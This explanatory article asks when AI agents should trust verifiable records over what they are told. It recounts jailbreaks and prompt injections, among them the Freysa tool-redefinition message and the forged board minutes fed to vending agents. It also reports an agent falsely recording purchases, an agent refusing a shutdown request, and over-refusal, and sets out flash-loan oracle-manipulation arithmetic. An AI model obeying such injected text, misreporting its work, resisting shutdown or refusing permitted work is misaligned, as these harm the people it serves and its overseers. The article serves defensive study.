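# When should an AI agent act on verifiable state instead of on what it is told?

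## What is the difference between acting on a claim and acting on state?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. Companies let such agents issue refunds, approve loans, pay invoices and release software. Nearly all of these actions are right only if certain facts are true. A refund, for instance, is right only if the customer paid and nobody has already returned the money. The agent can learn this from what someone tells it or from a record that the requester does not control.

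*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes that messages between agents carry their own evidence, and it gives a simple example. One agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81. The first agent adds that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the shop's server. Each of these is a claim, or testimony, which is a natural-language statement that something is true, offered to an agent as a reason to act.

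The receiving agent has only the sender's word for these claims, which could be false for several reasons. Language models sometimes report that a tool call succeeded when it failed. An attacker may have hidden instructions in a web page or email that the sending agent read (prompt injection). Or another program may be impersonating the sender. An agent that acts on claims pays out the $120 in all of these cases.

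The other policy is to act on verifiable state, meaning a recorded condition of a system that the agent can check without trusting the party that wants it to act. If the shop's payment database shows a $120 charge on order 81 and no earlier refund, that is verifiable state, provided the requesting agent cannot write to the database. A log that the requester keeps of its own behaviour is still a claim, because the requester controls what goes into it.

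### What a signature settles

Suppose the refund message arrives with a digital signature. The signer computes the signature from the message and a secret number called the private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature against the message, and the check fails if a single character has changed or the signer used a different key. NIST's *Digital Signatures* (2017), a page from the US standards agency, lists two resulting assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party, so the signer cannot easily deny signing later.

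Those assurances show who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, but not whether its content was true when it was sent or is still true now.

The signature check establishes less than it seems to, even about the sender, because it identifies only a key. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024), a review of blockchain use in accounting, points out that data can be traceable to a signature even when the signature can't be traced to a person who takes responsibility. The problem is worse for the refund, because the key belongs to the requesting agent, which is the party in doubt. As Ghosh points out, a lying agent can sign its lie with its own key.

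A digital signature can prove who issued a claim without proving that the claim is true. Anyone can publish a false MIT degree certificate, but only MIT can sign one with MIT's key, so a reader can detect the forgery. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, uses this example and finds the idea of a renowned university issuing a fake degree laughable. That is probably fair, but it is a judgement based on trust in MIT, not on the signature. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, the web standard for signed digital licences and diplomas, make the same distinction in their definitions, writing that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". The recipient first checks that a credential is an authentic and current statement of the issuer, then applies its own rules about which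 issuers to believe on which subjects.

In that standard, a credential is "current" if its issuer hasn't withdrawn it, which the recipient can check. But the facts may have changed without a withdrawal. Suppose the refund tests passed on Monday, a programmer changed the code on Tuesday, and the tests now fail. If the requesting agent cites Monday's record, the signature is valid and the tests did pass, but the refund code is now broken. When Ghosh tried 712 false messages on the protocol, the ten that got through all cited outdated records. Five cited a test pass that was followed by a failure, and five cited a file that a later write had replaced. Because the sender chooses which records to show, they can establish that something happened but not that nothing has happened since. An agent that reads the payment database itself does better because it sees the row for order 81 as it is at that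 moment, though even that reading can become outdated before the payment goes out.

### A program that nobody can persuade

Engineers have already built a large financial system, based on the blockchain, that does not act on claims at all. NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) describes blockchains as tamper-evident and tamper-resistant digital ledgers with no central repository and usually no central authority such as a bank or government. Many computers, called nodes, hold copies of the same list of transactions and apply the same rules to each new entry.

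A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that executes automatically and can read only data recorded there. It is restricted to that data because every node runs the contract for itself, and all the nodes must arrive at the same result. According to *Oracles*, a page of the developer documentation for Ethereum, a blockchain with thousands of nodes, the nodes can settle questions such as whether an account's owner signed a transaction and whether the account holds enough funds to cover it. If the contract looked up an exchange rate on a website instead, the rate might change between one node's request and the next, and the nodes would then compute different results and fail to agree.

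A smart contract receives a transaction with data in fixed fields and checks whether its conditions hold. It has no input for arguments, so a borrower cannot persuade a lending contract by explaining that the money will arrive tomorrow, and prompt injection does not work on it for the same reason.

But most agreements people care about depend on something that is not on the ledger. A contract that takes bets on a presidential election needs the result, and one that insures crops needs the rainfall. A service called an oracle supplies this data. Typically, a program outside the blockchain queries one or more sources and writes the answer into a contract on the ledger, where other contracts read it. The nodes can confirm that the oracle signed the entry, but not that the data in it is correct.

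This is the oracle problem. The contract needs outside facts that the blockchain cannot check, so it depends on whoever supplies them. Caldarelli (2022), in *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for Blockchain-Based Business Applications*, describes two ways for an application to fail. The data may be wrong at the source even though the oracle works correctly, or the oracle may corrupt correct data through a malfunction, tampering or collusion. In the later paper, Caldarelli calls the problem fundamentally epistemological. A blockchain can guarantee that data stays intact once recorded, but no engineering on the blockchain can extend that guarantee back to the moment of observation.

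*The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, describes two developers who write a contract that moves cryptocurrency between them depending on the temperature in a certain city. One of them bribes the oracle to report less than 10°C on a warmer day, or tampers with the thermometer, and collects the money. Suppose the contract pays out every day for a year based on the temperature on 1 February 2030. Even if everyone learns of the fraud on 2 February, nobody can correct the entry, and the payments continue unless the developers included a way to stop them when they wrote the contract. A clerk would have stopped paying on hearing the news, but the contract acts only on the recorded entry, so true objections have no more effect on it than false excuses.

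### Moving trust

An agent's designers can get some of this rigidity without a blockchain. An action gate is a fixed rule outside the language model that permits an action only if stated conditions on state hold. For the refund, it might require that the payment database show a charge of at least $120 on order 81 with no earlier refund, and that the approval system hold an unexpired approval by Alice for this order and at least this amount. The model can still read the request, draft the reply and propose the payment, but it cannot override the gate. In a demonstration by Ghosh, a request for $500 under Alice's $200 limit fails because the amount exceeds the limit, whatever text accompanies it. If the approval system is down, a gate that fails closed refuses the refund because it treats missing evidence as an unmet condition.

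Such conditions must tie the evidence to the request. In an early version of Ghosh's protocol, a receiver could take Alice's genuine approval of a $5 refund as grounds for paying $50.

A verifier is the program or party that checks the evidence and reports whether it supports a claim. Every verifier has a trust root, which is the party, key, device or data source whose trustworthiness the check assumes without testing. The three claims about the refund have different trust roots.

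| Claim | Evidence in place of the sender's word | Trust root |
|---|---|---|
| Alice approved up to $200 on order 81 | An entry in an approval system that the sender cannot write to | The operators of that system, and whoever can log in as Alice |
| The refund tests passed | A record from a separate service that ran them | That service, and whoever wrote the tests and their settings |
| The sender fetched the order from the shop's server | A network monitor's record of the connection | The monitor for the connection, the shop for the contents of the order |

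A record signed by the operator of the approval system, the test service or the monitor is an attestation, a signed statement by an identified party that it observed a given event or state. The receiving agent then has to trust the attesting party on that point instead of the requester. Ghosh acknowledges that a verifier establishes only that the signer signed the record, which may still be wrong, and that a thief with the signer's key can forge approvals in anyone's name. Test results can also mislead, because test programs read their settings from a folder to which the requesting agent may have had access, and with the wrong settings they run no tests and report success.

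The same thing happened when a dairy cooperative in northern Italy, troubled by counterfeits, began recording production data on a blockchain and printing a code on its products for customers to scan. The cooperative controlled the data, so the blockchain alone gave customers no reason to believe it. Caldarelli writes that the remedy is to record only cheeses certified by the authority for the protected D.O.P. designation. This shifts trust from the producer to a body the producer has no power over. Customers must now trust the certifiers and the consultant who uploads the data, and assume that nobody has copied the code onto another cheese.

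Whether shifting trust in this way is worthwhile depends on who or what the agent ends up trusting. Duley and colleagues distinguish trust in someone's competence from trust in their intentions. A separate test service has no stake in whether order 81 gets its refund, so trusting it instead largely removes the concern about intentions, but not the concern about competence, because the service can still be misconfigured.

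### Four kinds of fact

How much an agent can check depends on the kind of fact its action relies on. Entries in a ledger that the agent reads directly are the easiest to check. Some of these entries are themselves the fact, since an account on a blockchain holds whatever the ledger records it as holding. Checking whether the shop's books already show a refund on order 81 is nearly as simple and requires no judgement. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) checks a claim that a user's savings goal is $20,000 by having a program fetch the stored value and compare the two. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes programs for grading agents' work, gives such comparisons precedence over dialogue. If comparing the state before and after can show that the agent met a requirement, nothing in the dialogue may overturn that result.

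Events that a third party recorded, such as Alice's approval, the test run or a courier's scan of a returned parcel, are harder to check. The event is over, so the agent can only read somebody's record of it. Zhao (2026) says in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that whether to believe the record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside. The agent sends one to a press address after a user confirms in the chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, but the separate server that issues approvals has none for this email. The confirmation exists only in the agent's own log, which shows only that the interface registered a click under the user's account. The missing approval counts against the firm only if the server's log is complete. For another email in the same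 example, a storage migration has destroyed the log for the hour in question, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. Brömme (2026) makes the general point in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that a log can show that an event passed through the logger, but not that every relevant event did.

A person or device has to observe conditions in the physical or social world, such as the temperature in a city or the winner of an election, and a perfect record may preserve a wrong observation. The courier's scan establishes that the courier recorded a parcel, but not whether the parcel contains the jacket or a brick. Schemes that check claims against sources can blur this difference between what was recorded and what is true. *Pramana* (2026) also sorts agents' claims into four types, but by the agent's grounds for making them: measurement, inference, analogy and citation. It checks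 a measurement by fetching the source record and comparing the fields. A false temperature from a bribed oracle would pass because it matches the record exactly.

The last claims are judgements and predictions, such as whether the customer deserves the refund or whether a borrower will repay. There is no present state to check them against. The outcome of a prediction can be checked later, and oracle services rely on this. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025), which compares these services with the oracle at Delphi, observes that they do not yet report on the future. When asked for the result of a match, they wait some days until nobody disputes it. A lender cannot wait to see whether the borrower repays, because it has to decide before making the loan.

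When a gate depends on a judgement, it can check only that a named person made it. For example, if the claim is "Alice approved", the gate can confirm that someone with Alice's login approved this order and this amount. Zhao lists what she understood when she approved it among the things that can't be known even with every record present.

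## How easily are AI agents moved by false claims?

Without an action gate, only the language model's judgement can prevent a false claim from causing the agent to release money. Two public contests, in 2024 and 2025, gave strangers a reason to attack that judgement, and in both the agent eventually gave away what its instructions told it to protect.

### The Freysa game

On 22 November 2024, developers released a game in which an AI agent named Freysa controlled a pool of cryptocurrency. Anyone could pay to send it a message. Freysa had a tool named rejectTransfer and another named approveTransfer, which paid the pool to the sender and ended the game. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) quotes the standing instruction that Freysa would fail if it sent the money, "regardless of anything that is said". The first message cost $10, and each later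 message cost 0.78% more than the one before. Because 70% of the fees went into the pool, every failed attempt raised the prize.

Some players posed as security auditors. One wrote that approving the transfer would build trust between humanity and the machine. No message worked until the 482nd, when the player p0pular.eth won $47,316.05.

The winning message redefined the agent's transfer functions instead of arguing against the rule. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, published what appears to be its text, taken from the game's website. The message began by imitating the markers that end one session and open another, as if an administrator had logged in. It then correctly repeated that Freysa's purpose was to protect the treasury, and added that approveTransfer was for incoming money and rejectTransfer for outgoing money. The last line offered to contribute $100. Under those definitions,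 calling approveTransfer followed Freysa's instructions, and the agent called it.

The agent acted on two false claims, that approveTransfer received money and that $100 was on its way. Anyone could read the state that contradicted them. The game's public code showed that approveTransfer paid out the pool. The ledger would have shown that no $100 had arrived, and a blockchain account can receive money without anyone's approval.

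A gate for this agent would have been easy to write, because the rule had no exceptions and the transfer tool only had to block every transfer. But nobody would pay to play a game that couldn't be won, so the developers put the rule in the prompt, where the model reads it as text alongside the players' messages. The blockchain worked as designed when it moved the money, because the agent had the authority to make the transfer.

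### The newsroom vending machine

In mid-November 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner, the startup Andon Labs, put an agent in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's offices. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the next three weeks. The agent, Claudius, ran on Anthropic's Claude model. It started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and took requests in the newsroom's chat.

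At first Claudius refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, took more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. Her colleague Rob Barry made up a company rule about disclosing people's identities, told Claudius that it was breaking the rule, and said it must stop charging. All prices dropped to zero. Claudius also bought the PlayStation and a live fish, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

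Anthropic's second version had a newer model and a supervisor, another AI agent named Seymour Cash. For a while the two agents turned down discounts and special requests. Then Long posted a PDF describing the shop as a Delaware public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff. Long also included minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit vending.

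Claudius recognised the forgery and told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this was a fraud attempt. Seymour told Claudius not to accept directives from the minutes until one of four named colleagues had confirmed the meeting. After more discussion between the two agents, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

Seymour was persuaded that a board existed, had met and outranked it. When Seymour asked for "actual board member verification", it had already accepted that there was a board, and it was asking only for more testimony from people in the same chat who stood to get free snacks. It would have been more useful to check Delaware's register of corporations, where this corporation should have appeared, and to ask Andon Labs, which knew who had the authority to change Seymour's powers because it had set up the system.

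But a gate could have worked without settling the question of the board. According to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's own account of the wider experiment, the improved inventory system always shows Claudius what it paid for each item. A checkout that refused any price below that figure, unless Andon Labs lifted the limit, would have stopped both Barry's invented rule and Long's coup. It would also have blocked legitimate clearance sales of stale snacks, but that seems a tolerable loss.

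Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversation had grown too long for the model to keep track of its goals, and Anthropic said that this version had fewer guardrails than its public products. In its own account, Anthropic puts more weight on the training that makes models helpful, which it says led the agents to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Anthropic's own staff had persuaded Claudius in a similar way. During a vote on a name for the supervising agent, one employee said that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Counting the votes would have shown whether it was true. Procedures did help the shop, especially a prompt that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. The supervising agent helped little, perhaps because it ran on the same model and had the same blind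 spots.

### Sixty false documents

Both contests let people retry until something worked, so they can't show how often a single lie succeeds. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) measured this with 60 invented scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, an agent researching something for a user gets a misleading document from a search and must decide whether to include it in the summary the user will read.

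Each of 19 models faced the scenarios in four versions. In the first it saw only the document. In the others it also saw a sentence refuting the document, a critical assessment of the source, or both. These are the shares of false documents that six of the models passed on:

| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15% | 1.7% | 0% |
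| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 21.7% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

Without protection, the average rate was 88.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest. Fake charities got through almost every time, even with Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected all ten healthcare documents but relayed all ten about charities. Schlichtkrull had expected charities to be a problem because people give most just after a disaster, before good evidence has reached the web.

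The second column shows that, surprisingly, GPT-4.1 passed on nearly half of the documents even when given a refutation. For all 19 models, doubt about the source had a larger effect than a direct rebuttal of the content.

These figures probably overstate how well the protections work. Schlichtkrull supplied a relevant and correct refutation every time, while the best automated fact-checkers get about 60–65% of real-world claims right. All 60 documents were also attacks, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, may have done well partly because it was cautious. A fact-check is also just more text to the model. Someone able to plant a false document may be able to plant a false refutation of a true one, and Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers can poison the sources that fact-checkers use. Based on this evidence, Schlichtkrull advises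 care before giving agents the ability to make payments.

### Why filters for hidden instructions miss a lie

Much of the work on protecting agents has focused on prompt injection, and filters against it look for orders to the agent. Schlichtkrull compares two messages from a ticket seller. In the first, the seller offers tickets for £100 and tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In the second, the seller offers the same tickets and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter can catch the first message because it contains an order that doesn't belong in a web page. The second contains only information. The agent should buy if the refund is real and not if the seller is lying, but the words are the same in both cases, so a filter that examines only the words can't tell them apart.

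In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted false material in the search results of agents that recommend products and services. They tested 13 models released more recently than most of Schlichtkrull's. Orders to the agent hidden in a page's code worked 0.3% of the time on average. With Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, hidden orders worked in 2.3% of cases, while false statements of fact hidden in the same place worked in 18.2%.

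Forged evidence in plain view succeeded far more often. A single page made to look like an institution's won the agent's recommendation in 14.2% of cases, and three apparently unconnected pages that agreed with each other won it in 24.8%. The most effective combination, a fake authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both, succeeded in 37.2%. Repeating one source made little difference to Gemini 3 Flash, but each additional distinct source raised the attack's success rate, from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. It is sensible to look for corroboration, but a single attacker had written all of the corroborating pages here.

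### Newer models

Chen and colleagues recorded success rates across all attacks ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. At least on this test, some models now resist forged web pages almost completely. These rates are not directly comparable with Schlichtkrull's 88.6%, because Chen's agents also saw genuine search results and could search again.

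That resistance was narrower than it appears from the totals. The same researchers asked two of the strongest models which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a personal assistant program. With forged pages in the results, GPT-5.4-mini accepted an add-on that did not exist and gave the command to install it in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all ten. But it also refused to give a useful answer in all ten cases where nobody had tampered with the results, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that it can tell true from false.

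Doubting a false claim may not do much to stop an agent from acting on it either. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices asking for passwords, payments or changes to schedules and procedures. Five models first rated each notice's credibility from one to seven. The user then asked the model to do what the notice requested, and the model received simulated tools for doing so. The models carried out the requests in 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated three or lower, depending on the model.

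Gemini 3.6 Flash, the only one of the five that isn't a small or medium-sized open model, had the lowest figure. It rejected every request for money or passwords, but acted on 48% of the notices about schedules and procedures, which it had rated 1.7 on average. When it wasn't first asked about credibility, its overall rate of harmful actions rose from 29% to 48%. A warning about misinformation reduced the rate to 7%, but also reduced the share of genuine requests the model completed from 89% to 48%.

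The models acted on notices they distrusted partly because the user had explicitly asked for the action, and a model might reasonably suppose that the user knew more about a changed schedule than it did. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to deal with it, the models acted on 27% of the notices they distrusted, down from 67%. They had no way to check these notices, and the set-up had no action gate to make use of the tool depend on evidence.

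True statements can mislead models too. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the material a model was given. The sentence was supported by a real source but chosen to weaken the step from the evidence to the right conclusion. They tested 18 models on biomedical questions and on finding security flaws in code. With ten attempts per question, the attack overturned 54.9% of initially correct answers from proprietary models and 80% from open ones. A checker that compares each sentence with its source can pass these additions, because the source does support them. Carefully fabricated evidence also works. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), it cut the accuracy of seven models, including GPT-5, by 43.8% to 82.5%, although the same models reliably spotted misinformation without it.

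### Live systems in 2026

In the clearest case outside a laboratory, intruders took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant without needing a clever argument. Instructions for doing so spread on Telegram at the end of May 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the assistant would add a new email address to an existing account as part of resetting a password. The intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. According to MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026), the assistant changed the address without any verification check. Meta says it has fixed the flaw (IBTimes UK, *The Chatbot Asked No Questions*, 2026).

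The intruders simply claimed, falsely, that the account was theirs. They would have failed if Meta's system had first sent a code to the address already on file. But that check also shuts out owners who have lost access to their old email, and they are among the people most likely to need a support assistant, so it is understandable to want to let the model use its judgement.

In February 2026, a stranger asked a trading agent known as Lobstar Wilde for four SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the agent, whose session had been reset, sent its entire holding of its own cryptocurrency, worth about $441,000. Persuasion only partly explains the loss. The agent could not check whether the story was true, but a fixed limit on the size of a transfer would have kept the loss to a few coins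 either way.

Agents can reject forgeries. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 journalists at *Fortune* place orders with an agent called Vendo. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that one of them forged a letter on the hotel's letterhead saying a request was officially approved, and Vendo refused it. But under the load of dozens of requests, Vendo also recorded items as procured when it had not procured them. Anyone who relied on those notes would have been acting on a false claim made by the agent itself.

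It is not yet settled who pays when an agent falls for a fraud. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, argues that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI that people ask for help, and that regulation has not caught up.

### Why an agent should still listen

Agents should still listen to what people tell them. Schlichtkrull calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug", since an agent that searches for information is no use if nothing it finds can change its mind. In the vending experiment, an Anthropic employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign. Seymour cancelled the deal after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An agent that nobody could correct would have gone ahead, just as the temperature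 contract keeps paying after the fraud is discovered.

In the Vendo case, the agent that refused the forged letter also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control back to a human. This showed the same good judgement if the journalist had no authority over the agent, but refusing someone in charge would have been a much worse failure than buying the wrong snacks. The wording of such a request isn't enough to establish whether the person making it has authority.

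One approach is for an agent to consider what it would give up by acting on a claim that turned out to be false. The employee who mentioned the onion law offered no proof, but if the law hadn't existed, the shop would have lost only one small contract. An agent can accept many corrections of that kind unchecked. But it has to judge a request by its actual effect, not by how cautious it sounds. Barry's rule and Long's minutes both called for Claudius to stop doing something, but it stopped charging for goods, which then left the machine for free.

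### Training a model to take the right advice

Developers can try to make the model better at choosing which claims to accept, instead of limiting the actions a claim can trigger. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) observe that a model trained only to resist persuasion becomes stubborn, while one trained only to accept it becomes gullible. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, rewards the model for resisting persuasion when it should and accepting it when it should.

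They had two small models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies under different instructions, for instance to argue from logic or emotion, or to be receptive or resistant. The debate therefore branched into a tree of possible conversations. Each reply *y* then received a score:

*s(y)* = *correct(y)* + the sum of *s(y′)* over the replies *y′* that directly follow it

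Here *correct(y)* is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply that keeps the right answer and leads to two more right answers scores 3, and one that gives in and leads only to wrong answers scores 0. The researchers trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. In the training cases, the better reply resisted as often as it gave way.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model trained in the study. The first column gives the share of cases in which the model accepted misinformation after repeated argument. The second column covers debates in which the other side was wrong, and the third covers debates in which it was right. The last column gives accuracy on trivia questions after a user has asked "Are you sure?"

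| Training | Adopts misinformation | Right when the other side is wrong | Right when the other side is right | Right after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 55.7% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 73.4% |

The untrained model answered 73.1% of the trivia questions correctly before the user expressed doubt, and a single sceptical remark with no argument lowered its accuracy by 33 percentage points. Balanced training removed that loss. The model trained only to resist persuasion rejected misinformation well but accepted a valid correction in fewer than one case in seven, and in some training runs it refused to answer questions at all. Balanced training also made the model steadier in debates with a weaker model.

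Kanaan and colleagues trained two small models to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, a task closer to an agent's work. After training, Llama 3.1 8B took the harmful action on 27.3% of real scam messages and false claims from fact-checking archives, down from 77.5%. That drop was measured with the question about credibility asked first. Without the question, the trained model still acted on 70.9%, so much of the protection depended on a prompt that a deployed agent might never receive.

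The more basic limit is that a model with balanced training switches to whichever answer seems more plausible to it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted such a model's choice about 96% of the time from only two numbers, the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. Knowing whether the alternative was correct did not significantly improve the prediction. Relying on plausibility works for trivia because the training data includes a great deal about football finals and car companies, so what the model finds plausible is often true. But the training data contains nothing about order 81. "Alice approved a refund of up to $200" is equally plausible whether or not she did, and a competent fraudster will choose an amount that sounds right.

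## How do attackers change a price that a contract trusts?

A lending contract doesn't act on a borrower's claims, but a dishonest borrower can try to change the price it reads. In this attack, called oracle manipulation, the attacker changes the data an oracle reports, or the market it reads, to profit from a contract that relies on it. The attacker can make a real trade that moves the market price, which the oracle then reports accurately, without forging data or stealing keys.

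### Lending against collateral

A lending contract can't check a borrower's credit history or sue for repayment, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) gives the example of a contract that requires collateral worth 150% of the loan. When ether, the currency of Ethereum, trades at $400, a deposit of 375 ether is worth $150,000 and secures a loan of $100,000. A borrower who defaults loses collateral worth more than the loan, so it makes sense to repay. But if the contract wrongly reads the price as $800, it lends $200,000 against the same deposit, and the borrower gains $50,000 by defaulting.

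The price often comes from an automated market maker, a contract that holds a pool of two currencies and trades with anyone at a price set by a formula. In the most common design, the pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, and every trade must leave the product *xy* unchanged. The price of a token is *y/x*. Buying tokens adds dollars to the pool and removes tokens, so the price rises.

To multiply the price by *r*, a buyer must leave the pool with √*r* times as many dollars and 1/√*r* times as many tokens, because only those amounts keep the product the same while raising the ratio by *r*. The buyer therefore pays in:

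(√*r* − 1)*y* dollars

In a pool of 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, where a token costs $1,000, a buyer can double the price by spending about $414,000 on 293 tokens.

The buyer can recover most of that money. If the buyer sells the 293 tokens back before anyone else trades, the pool returns the $414,000 less about $2,500 in fees, at 0.3% per trade. If other traders react first, they sell their own tokens to the pool at the raised price until the price is back at $1,000. The buyer is then left with tokens worth $293,000 and has lost about $121,000. These traders, called arbitrageurs, correct false prices, but they need time to act.

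### Flash loans

An attacker can borrow the $414,000 with a flash loan, which requires no collateral but must be repaid within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none do. If the last step fails to repay the loan, the nodes discard the whole transaction and the lender still has the money. Lenders can therefore offer very large sums to strangers. Arbitrageurs can't correct the price partway through, because nobody else can trade between the steps.

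Suppose the attacker spends a flash loan on tokens, which raises their price by a factor of *r*, and then deposits the tokens as collateral. If the contract lends a fraction *λ* of the collateral's reported value, the new loan is *λ*√*r* times what the attacker paid for the tokens. The attack makes a profit when *λ*√*r* is greater than one, which means *r* must be greater than 1/*λ*². With the 150% rule, *λ* is two-thirds, so the attacker has to raise the price by a factor of more than 2.25.

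These are the figures for the same pool, ignoring fees:

| Price multiplied by | Dollars paid in | Tokens received | Loss if others restore the price first | Loan against the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $414,000 | 293 | $121,000 | $391,000 |
| 4 | $1,000,000 | 500 | $500,000 | $1,333,000 |
| 25 | $4,000,000 | 800 | $3,200,000 | $13,333,000 |
| 100 | $9,000,000 | 900 | $8,100,000 | $60,000,000 |

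To quadruple the price, the attacker borrows $1,000,000, then repays it from the second loan and keeps $333,000. The lending contract is left with 500 tokens that will soon be worth $500,000. Doubling the price isn't profitable with this method, although it can be for someone who already owns many tokens and can deposit those too.

The cost of moving a token's price depends on how many dollars are in the pool where it trades, but the attacker's gain depends on how much the lending contract can lend, which may be far more. A small market that sets the price for a large lender is therefore the obvious target.

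### Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg carried out the best-known attack of this kind in October 2022, against Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that runs on smart contracts. He traded with himself to build up a position in perpetuals, contracts whose value followed the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on other platforms, which raised the price that Mango's oracle reported and increased the value of his position. He borrowed about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency against the position. Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

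In 2024 a jury disagreed and convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the first two convictions and acquitted him of the third charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). He threw out the first two because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, which left open whether the trading was lawful.

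The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because fraud requires a false representation, and the judge found none. The platform had measured the value of the collateral itself instead of relying on a claim from Eisenberg, so he "didn't represent anything untrue". Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function carried any duty to repay. Eisenberg had made no statement to anyone, unlike a borrower who lies to a loan officer about the value of a house. A lender that relies on verifiable state instead of claims may therefore lose some of the law's protection against fraud.

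Prosecutors appealed in December 2025, and the appeal appears to be undecided. They argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide explained what borrowers owed. They also compare Mango's program to those that banks use to approve loans. If that comparison is right, the ruling matters well beyond cryptocurrency, since banks' programs also read records without talking to anyone. *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that the ruling is limited. The court considered what Mango's code permitted only for conduct on Mango, and judged the trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market.

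### A five-dollar trade

The attack on YieldBlox on 22 February 2026 took much less money. YieldBlox ran a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain and accepted USTRY, a token that represents US Treasury debt and normally trades at about $1.05. The pool's oracle, Reflector, took all trades of USTRY on Stellar's exchange over 300 seconds and computed an average weighted by volume:

average price = (*p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …)

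Here *p* is the price of each trade and *v* is the number of tokens traded. In a busy market, one trade at an unusual price hardly moves this average. But USTRY's only market maker, a firm that keeps offers to buy and sell open, had withdrawn. According to the security company Halborn, nobody had traded for 15 minutes. When a window contains only one trade, the formula returns the price of that trade.

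Rekt's *Yieldblox* reports that one of the attacker's accounts offered just over one USTRY for sale at $107 late on 21 February, and that another of the attacker's accounts bought a twentieth of a token from it at roughly that price at ten past midnight. The trade cost about $5, which went to the attacker's own account. If other people had traded $53 worth of USTRY at the normal price in the same five minutes, the average price would have stayed within 10% of the true value, and the attacker would have had to trade more.

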